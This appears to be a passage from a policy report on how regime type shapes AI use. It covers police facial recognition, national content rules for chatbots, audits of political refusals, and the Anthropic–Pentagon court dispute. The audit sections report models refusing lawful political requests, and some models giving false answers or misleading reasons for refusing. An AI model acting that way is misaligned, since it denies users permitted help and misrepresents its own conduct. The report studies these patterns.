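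Police in democracies also watch protesters. Baltimore police used facial recognition to monitor and arrest them, according to Feldstein's 2019 paper. A report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes American officers using Flock's network to track protesters and activists. Indian police have used facial recognition to find protesters and in sweeps of poor neighbourhoods where many Muslims live.

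Moscow's police go further, and by 2022 had used Sfera to detain 141 people for protesting. Residents who had protested in the past also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun. Sania and colleagues found no equivalent in the four systems from democracies, though American protesters have reason to worry that police will record their presence and use the record later.

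The gap between democracies and authoritarian states is widest in detention. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to facial recognition as of March 2026. Christopher Gatlin was jailed for 17 months for an assault he did not commit, and took two years to clear his name. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

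The Carnegie Endowment (2019) quotes a US State Department figure that the authorities in Xinjiang had "arbitrarily detained" between one and two million people with the help of surveillance systems. This figure and the nine known wrongful arrests in the United States measure different things, and both are uncertain. Nine is a minimum, because many wrongful arrests never come to light, and the Xinjiang figure is a rival government's estimate that is now several years old. But no plausible correction would bring the two numbers close. Even if the State Department overestimated tenfold, the lower figure would still be 100,000 people. Detention in Xinjiang was also the policy, whereas the American arrests were mistakes that courts could correct.

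This contrast does not show the gap between a typical autocracy and a typical democracy. Feldstein calls Xinjiang an extreme case, and many autocracies lack both China's technology and its network of local officials. The difference between a weak democracy and an autocracy that holds elections might be much smaller, but nobody has yet compared enough of them on detention or the punishment of dissent to know.

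The comparison also changes when it includes people outside a state's borders. Lavender is the only one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues connect directly to killing. Israel, which they classed as a democracy, built it. Armies at war work under different rules from police, so this doesn't show that Israel treats its own citizens as China treats Uyghurs. But Israeli elections offer little protection to the people Lavender affects, as American elections do for foreigners the NSA spies on.

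## Content rules: what governments forbid AI systems to say

Governments also control what AI systems tell people. China bans chatbots from producing content that threatens the state, while European and British laws mostly address crime, deception and harm to children. The US government has set conditions on the political slant of output from the models it buys. If regime type matters here, it should affect whom the rules protect and whether anyone can challenge them.

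### China's rules and the test behind them

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that use the technology only internally are exempt. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also covers terrorism, obscenity, discrimination and "fake and harmful information".

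A service that could influence public opinion or help people mobilise must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. Providers that discover illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. Regulators can issue warnings, suspend services and have foreign services blocked.

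Users can report a chatbot that breaks these rules, and companies must handle complaints. But the Measures give nobody a right to an answer about politics, and they include no appeal process for companies the regulator punishes. Those companies would have to rely on general administrative law, and challenges to the Chinese state under that law seldom succeed.

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns the broad phrases of the Measures into numbers. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk and describes three tests of a model's answers:

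1. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers all 31 risks. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every risk.
2. They ask at least 300 questions that the model is supposed to refuse. It should refuse at least 95% of them.
3. They ask at least 300 questions that the model is supposed to answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". It should refuse no more than 5%.

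Because of the third test, a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics. The chatbot has to answer many of them without harming the national image. Refusal rates therefore understate state control, since an answer that repeats the official history does not count as a refusal. The state also controls what models are trained on, as companies must reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

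The refusal thresholds are in an appendix labelled "for reference", and the standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely. But regulators do enforce the political rules. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes a campaign between April and July 2025 in which companies improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content.

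Most of the 31 risks listed in China's rules would be familiar to a European regulator. They include age discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. Only a few are about protecting the state itself, so a count of forbidden topics would make the rules look more ordinary than they are.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means models should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means they should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's definition of DEI includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

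The order binds only companies that supply the government, and it says officials should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold privately. Developers may build in ideological judgments if users ask for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can make these judgments visible by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. If a supplier breaks the terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system.

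The rules have changed several times since then. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo, dropped the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, exempted national security systems and was set to expire after two years. Agencies may ask suppliers what they changed in a model to comply with a foreign government's regulations. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May.

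The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has also proposed a standard contract clause for AI. Its March draft again named DEI as a dogma, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). A revised version bars "ideological dogma" in general. According to another law firm, Jenner & Block, officials could test a supplier's model without warning and would have to reveal their benchmarks only if they used the results against the supplier. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes new protections, including written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

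### Europe, Britain and India

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans certain uses of AI, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, and requires labels on deepfakes, but it does not list forbidden opinions. The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, so it affects AI mainly when a company builds AI into one of them. Platforms must deal with content that is illegal under EU or national law. The largest must also reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse and elections.

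Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to protect users from illegal content, and children from material such as pornography and encouragement of suicide. The Act did not cover some chatbots, and in February 2026 the government announced it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

India regulates AI output mainly through its Information Technology Rules of 2021. Under amendments from February 2026, platforms must label realistic AI-generated audio and video and have three hours to obey an official order to remove content.

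| Rule | What it forbids | Who decides | Whom it binds | Penalty | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures | Subversion, harm to the nation's image or social stability; also obscenity, discrimination, false information | Internet regulator and other ministries | Every AI service offered to the mainland public | Warning, suspension, criminal charges | No appeal in the Measures; general administrative law only |
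| US: order on "woke AI" | Hidden ideological judgments; untruthful answers | Each purchasing agency | Suppliers of language models to the federal government | Loss of contract, removal costs | Suppliers, through contract disputes; the order itself creates no enforceable rights |
| EU: AI Act | Harmful manipulation and other banned uses; unlabelled deepfakes | National authorities and the European Commission | Companies and public bodies that provide or use AI in the EU | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Companies, in court |
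| EU: Digital Services Act | Content illegal under EU or national law; unmanaged systemic risks | National regulators; the Commission for the largest services | Online platforms, search engines and other intermediaries | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Companies in court; users through the platform, dispute bodies or courts |
| UK: Online Safety Act | Illegal content; material harmful to children | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Services where users share content, search engines, pornography sites | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Companies, at a tribunal; users can complain to the service |
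| India: IT Rules | Unlawful content; unlabelled synthetic media | Courts and government officials | Online platforms and other intermediaries | Loss of legal immunity for users' content | Users, to government-appointed committees; users and companies, in the High Courts |

Of the rules in the table, only China's make protecting a political system a general condition of offering AI to the public. The American order is the only one written specifically about a model's ideology, but a company can avoid it by not selling to the government.

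Companies also write their own rules. The Future of Free Speech's *New Report* (2025) announced a comparison that assesses laws and company rules separately. The think tank, based at Vanderbilt University, ranks the AI laws of the United States, the EU, China, India, Brazil and South Korea by how well they protect expression, and tests chatbots from eight companies on lawful but controversial requests. Separate assessments are necessary because users can't tell from a refusal whether a law or a company's policy caused it.

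### How often models refuse political requests

In a peer-reviewed study published in 2026, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. They tested every model in Chinese and all but one in English as well.

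In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek's 2025 model refused about 36% of the time. The Chinese models sometimes gave false answers instead of refusing, and one described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Most of the models date from 2023, so the exact rates are out of date.

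*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies newer models and gives a better idea of what triggers the refusals. It uses 72 political requests for lawful, nonviolent activities, such as organising a petition. Each request has three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and only the cities and the name of the government differ between them. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of those set abroad. Four American models refused 23% and 0%.

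Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. They refused 24% of requests to express support for the government and 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of it. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might lead people to organise. But the models were less tolerant than those censors, refusing 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone.

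When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models were more likely to deflect, for example by directing the user to official channels. Such replies made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An audit that counts only outright refusals would miss them.

American models look less open when the questions concern several authoritarian countries. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It collected 13,524 answers to seven types of request, all in English and sent from Australia. Two of the types asked for critical material, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain or the United States, and 34% when it was in Cambodia, China, Saudi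 Arabia, Thailand or Turkey.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the largest gaps, refusing 16% for the first group and 59% for the second, the restrictive countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none for the first group and 30% for the second. Two DeepSeek models refused 30% and 35% for the second group, so on this test they were no stricter than some American models. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused nothing for either group.

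### Refusals required by law and refusals chosen by companies

Chinese law probably causes many of the refusals by Chinese models. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on Pan and Xu's 30 less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality or caution is unlikely to explain it. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused 10% of questions in Chinese, while the three later ones refused between 32% and 60%. But ChatGLM is a single early model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the difference.

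Some of these refusals probably go beyond what the law requires. When Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models to classify requests instead of carrying them out, three correctly classified 95% of the simple criticism as involving no mobilisation. The models could distinguish criticism from organising, but often refused both. One explanation is that companies, under threat of punishment, choose to refuse some permitted requests because allowing a forbidden answer is riskier.

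The Interim Measures do not apply to a model that an American cloud company runs for a user in Australia. DeepSeek's models still refused requests from the Oversight Board under roughly those conditions, with the cloud providers' additional safety filters turned off. A company in a democracy that builds a product on a Chinese model may therefore import some of the model's restrictions without any order from Beijing.

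No American law requires a chatbot to refuse to satirize the king of Thailand, so the American models' refusals need another explanation. Developers may worry that users could go to prison for handing out a flyer. They may also have trained models to respect local laws without considering whether those laws are just. Google's Gemini 3 Pro told the Australian tester that it could not violate Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy.

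However, models' own explanations are poor evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president on the grounds that it did not target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it made one against Trump all five times the Board asked.

Some of China's influence on AI models may come through their training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Chinese training text includes state media and lacks much of what censors have deleted, so Chinese policy can affect an American model without a legal order or a deliberate choice by the company.

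Other refusals have little to do with governments. The models in the Board's test declined to give political opinions 41% of the time for both groups of countries, probably because some developers want their models to stay neutral. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when asked in Russian, but noted that a model sometimes refuses only because it doesn't recognise a politician's name. The Future of Free Speech concluded in early 2024 that companies' vague rules were restricting speech too much, but found that some models were becoming more open by April 2025.

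An audit of models from different countries is only indirect evidence of how their governments' rules compare, because American companies can reproduce the restrictions of authoritarian states and Chinese companies can refuse more than their government demands. The texts of the laws are better evidence of what each government wants.

### Do democracies steer models too?

Critics can also cite those texts. At the signing of the American order, Trump said that people did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Brookings, a Washington think tank, asks what a ban on dogmas "such as DEI" means in practice. A supplier that can't be sure what the ban covers may remove anything an official might dislike. If it sells the same model to the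 public, the public gets the altered version.

India's case is closer to protecting rulers. In February 2024 Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. A minister accused Google of breaking the law. The government then advised companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models to the public, but withdrew that demand within weeks after an outcry.

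Defenders of the comparative claim reply that shielding rulers from criticism differs in kind from banning fraud or abuse. People protected by a fraud law can still criticise the politicians who passed it, but a ban on harming the nation's image protects the government from its own citizens and makes it harder for them to discover that they share a grievance. This account fits Liu and colleagues' finding that Chinese models were most restrictive about people organising in China.

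The distinction is a good one, but it does not divide democracies neatly from autocracies, because a democracy can give politicians special legal protection. Since 2021 German law has provided heavier penalties for insulting politicians than for insulting other people. The Digital Services Act relies on national law to define illegal content, so platforms have to take such offences into account. Germany still differs greatly from China, because Germans can vote against a chancellor and publish their reasons.

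### Misinformation and government contracts

Bans on misinformation are harder to classify because someone has to decide what is false. Britain's offence of sending false communications is fairly narrow because the sender must know that the message is false and intend it to cause real harm. China's ban on "fake and harmful information" has no such limits, and officials can apply it to a true report that embarrasses them.

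In 2023 India gave a government unit the power to label online content about the government's own business as fake or misleading. Platforms that left such content up risked losing their legal immunity. The government presented the rule as protection against falsehood, but the rule would have made the government the judge of claims about itself. The Bombay High Court struck it down in September 2024, after the comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged it. In this case, the court's decision did much more to distinguish India from an autocracy than the text of the rule did.

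The Digital Services Act does not ban false statements that are otherwise lawful. But "civic discourse" is a vague term, and a platform facing a fine of 6% of its turnover may remove lawful posts to be safe. Chinese companies face the same incentive, although the European Commission has to give reasons, which a company can contest in court.

The American procurement order is an even harder case for the reply because it takes a side in a domestic political dispute, naming ideas associated with the president's opponents as a threat to reliable AI. It neither shields the president from criticism nor bans fraud or abuse. A government can reasonably refuse to buy inaccurate tools, such as a chatbot that rewrites history, but that would justify a rule against all distortion, and the original order singled out one ideology. The later memo is easier to defend because it dropped that example.

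So far there is little sign that American models protect the American government. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each produced every flyer against Trump that the Oversight Board requested in March 2026, the month of the deadline for agencies' new purchasing policies. But these models were already on the market, so the test shows little about how the contracts will affect later ones. It also cannot detect changes in how models discuss race or sex, where the order would be most likely to have an effect. A government can also pressure a supplier in ways that no published clause describes, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

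## Whether checks hold when a government wants the tool

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Two federal courts have examined the facts and reached opposite conclusions, which makes the dispute the best recent test of what a company in a democracy can do when its government wants to set the terms for using an AI system. Older cases from Europe and the United States show how courts and legislatures perform when the people affected have fewer resources than Anthropic.

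### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and launches a strike by itself.

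Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once the military had the model, Anthropic could not see how the military used it, alter it, or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar language into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that its model, Claude, was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

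A contract that allows "all lawful uses" of an AI system protects citizens from surveillance only as well as the law does. Agencies already buy location records, and if an AI system can combine millions of them into profiles of individual people, such a contract may allow it. But the dispute was about what a contract would permit, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon was planning to do this.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

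Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, even on non-military work. Hours later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

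### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March under two laws. Both let the government exclude a supplier whose products might be sabotaged, but the laws differ in wording and in where a supplier can sue, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on military technology purchases | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
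| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Safeguards | Consultation within the department, a written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, notice to Congress | A similar written finding; notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which can come afterwards if the matter is urgent |
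| Where the supplier sues | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Blocked in March 2026, ruled unlawful in August | Upheld 2–1 in September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the § 3252 label on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. The injunction left the Pentagon free to switch from Claude to other suppliers by lawful means (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the administration complied.

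In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin went further and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing, exceeded its authority under the statute and acted without a reasoned basis. She rejected only one of the company's main claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The government had changed its account of the danger during the case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the four-page memo justifying the label, first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it had no such access, the government argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin found no record of any supply-chain concern before Hegseth's ultimatum, and no sign that officials had considered a milder measure. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day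 after the formal decision to say they were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, in a passage MeriTalk quoted. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify excluding the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

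Judges Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They noted in the majority opinion that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. They added that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

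Lin had discussed two similar incidents and thought they proved little. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The D.C. Circuit majority also read the 2018 law broadly. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without bad motives, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. On this reading, a company that openly limits what its product may do can be a supply-chain risk, just like one that hides malicious code in it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop hostile actors who use deception. CCIA,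 a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that ordinary licence terms could now get a contractor excluded.

### Speech or refusal?

Because the two statutes are worded differently, Lin and the D.C. Circuit could both be right about what each law allows, but the wording can't explain why they disagreed about the government's motive.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the reasoning. In the majority's account, Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it more work. Amodei argued for limits again in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January,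 and negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted against the company only when he rejected the contract term.

Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same few days because the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. But the ultimatum also expired that day, so the timing doesn't show whether the punishment was for speaking out or for refusing. Lin's better evidence is Michael's memo, which says the risk grew because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That is hard to reconcile with the majority's view that speech played no part, though the memo lists the contract terms first, which gives the majority some support.

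The courts also assigned the burden of proof differently. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The majority in Washington described causation as something Anthropic had to prove.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured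 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In California, the government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government would probably also appeal Lin's final ruling.

### What the dispute shows about checks

Defenders of the comparative claim can point out that Anthropic sued the defence department during a war while its chief executive kept criticising the government's position. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on its side. Within a month a judge stopped the most damaging measure, the order that contractors cut all ties. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.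 The § 4713 exclusion is much narrower, covering only the Pentagon and work that contractors do for it.

Critics of the frame can point to what happened over Anthropic's two limits. The company's exclusion remained in force at the Pentagon, which wanted the limits removed, and a rival took on Pentagon work within hours. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and any company now considering raising them has seen that it could be excluded too. Congress has passed no law against the kind of surveillance that Anthropic refused to support.

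The Pentagon may not have gotten everything it wanted from OpenAI. Their agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", though Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. But if the Pentagon can choose among several suppliers, one company's refusal does little to protect the public unless the others refuse too.

The courts protected the company that objected much better than they protected the people it was worried about. Neither case was about whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. That would take a separate lawsuit, which is hard to bring when the surveillance is secret.

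The Pentagon's supporters also argue on democratic grounds that voters elect the president but not Amodei. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the appeals court majority as writing that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a crucial supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

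The argument that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI is a good objection to relying on companies, whose owners can change their minds or sell to someone else. It is a weaker defence of what Hegseth did, because the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without labelling Anthropic a security risk, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. By the same argument, Congress is the obvious body to write the limits, but it has left the question to a contract negotiation.

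### A Chinese company in the same position

A Chinese AI company facing this demand from the People's Liberation Army could object in private, work slowly or claim technical problems. It could not sue, as Anthropic did, because Chinese courts do not hear administrative suits about defence. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.

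Public criticism would also be dangerous. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, accused Chinese financial regulators of stifling innovation. Within two weeks the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The sale would have been the largest in history at the time. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. Alibaba accepted the fine, and Ma stayed out of public view for months.

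Regulators had real reasons to worry about Ant's lending, so it is hard to prove that they were punishing Ma for his speech. The American courts faced the same difficulty with Hegseth's motives, but two of them made the government produce its records and answer the accusation. No Chinese court examined why the authorities had stopped Ant's share sale.

The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi has even used American courts against the Pentagon. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. A federal judge blocked the decision in March, and the Pentagon agreed to remove the listing in May. Xiaomi could not have brought a similar case against the Chinese military in China.

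These examples support the comparative claim as it applies to suppliers. They are weaker evidence that democratic armies end up with more restrained AI, since the Pentagon could seek another supplier after Anthropic refused.

### How long other remedies took

Anthropic knew immediately what the government had done to it, could afford excellent lawyers and could show large losses. Few people whose faces are scanned by police cameras have any of these advantages. Courts and legislatures have taken much longer to help these people, when they have helped at all.

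| Test | First use | Remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales Police, live facial recognition | Mid-2017 | Court of Appeal ruling, August 2020 | About 3 years |
| SyRI, Dutch welfare-fraud system | Authorised in 2014 | Hague district court ruling, February 2020 | Up to 6 years |
| EU, live biometric identification | Police trial at a Berlin station, August 2017 | AI Act ban with exceptions, in force February 2025 | About 7½ years |
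| San Francisco, facial recognition | Police said they had stopped testing it in 2017 | City ban, May 2019 | None; the ban preceded regular use |
| Section 702, US intelligence surveillance | 2008 | Congress rejected a warrant rule in April 2024 | Nearly 16 years without this remedy |

In *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Ed Bridges sued because police cameras had probably scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. He lost in 2019 but won on appeal. The appeal judges held that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where to put the cameras, and that the force had not properly checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. But they found the use of the cameras proportionate and did not ban facial recognition. South Wales Police revised its policies and resumed using it, and British police have since added more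 camera vans.

A lawsuit ended SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined records on tax, benefits, housing and debt to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups and a trade union sued, and the court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because neither the people it flagged nor the judges could check how it worked. The government did not appeal. In 2024, however, parliament passed a broader law on data-sharing between agencies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

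The EU legislated for all its members instead of waiting for a court to examine each system. The AI Act bans the police from using live biometric scanning to identify people in public, with three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism, and finding suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance.

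In an emergency, the police can start scanning without approval if they request it within 24 hours. The Act does not apply to national security at all, and searches of recorded footage fall under looser rules. An authoritarian government might claim the same exceptions, so how well the ban works depends largely on the judges who interpret them.

American city bans on facial recognition came fastest, but local politicians could reverse them just as quickly and police could find ways around them. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run facial-recognition searches for them at least five times since the city's ban. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and in July 2022 allowed it again for violent crimes. In 2025 the *Post* found that officers there had been receiving automatic alerts from a private network of live cameras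 for two years, although the city's rules allowed searches only for particular suspects.

The clearest case of checks failing is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's name. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that agents had improperly searched for people arrested at racial-justice protests, for suspects in the attack on the Capitol, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

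In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress then renewed the programme and widened the range of businesses that must assist with it. At the end of that year a federal judge in New York ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for the messages of Agron Hasbajrami, whom it had arrested in 2011. The judge still let the government keep its evidence, so the ruling did not help him.

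Oversight changed the FBI's behaviour. Under pressure from the surveillance court and Congress, the bureau tightened its internal rules, and its searches for Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. The first figure is a high estimate that includes many duplicates, but duplicates alone cannot explain such a large drop. Congress wrote some of the new rules into law in 2024. A later FBI director could still order many more searches without needing a judge's approval for each one.

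In most of these cases the authorities had years to use a system before any remedy came, and the remedy often left them able to adopt something similar later. This does restrain governments, but less than the word "checks" suggests, and it depends on judges, legislators and journalists remaining free to challenge the next system.

### The falling scores

V-Dem and Freedom House try to measure that freedom. In its 2026 report, which covers 2025, V-Dem lowered the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. The country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in one year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem found the greatest damage in Congress's ability to limit the president, while its measures of elections held steady.

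Freedom House recorded a smaller decline, cutting the American score from 84 to 81 out of 100 in its 2026 edition, and still rated the country Free. The score had fallen from 94 to 83 between 2010 and 2020, so a large part of the decline since 2010 came before Trump's second term.

Freedom House and V-Dem differ partly because of their methods. A country can lose a good deal of judicial independence before Freedom House's analysts deduct a whole point, while V-Dem's index gives heavy weight to limits on the executive, where V-Dem found the American losses.

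Democratic backsliding is a serious problem for some members of any democratic coalition, but not for all. Israel lost its status as a liberal democracy in V-Dem's ratings for 2023, for the first time in more than 50 years. Freedom House gave India 63 points out of 100 in its 2025 edition, while Germany and Britain both scored above 90.

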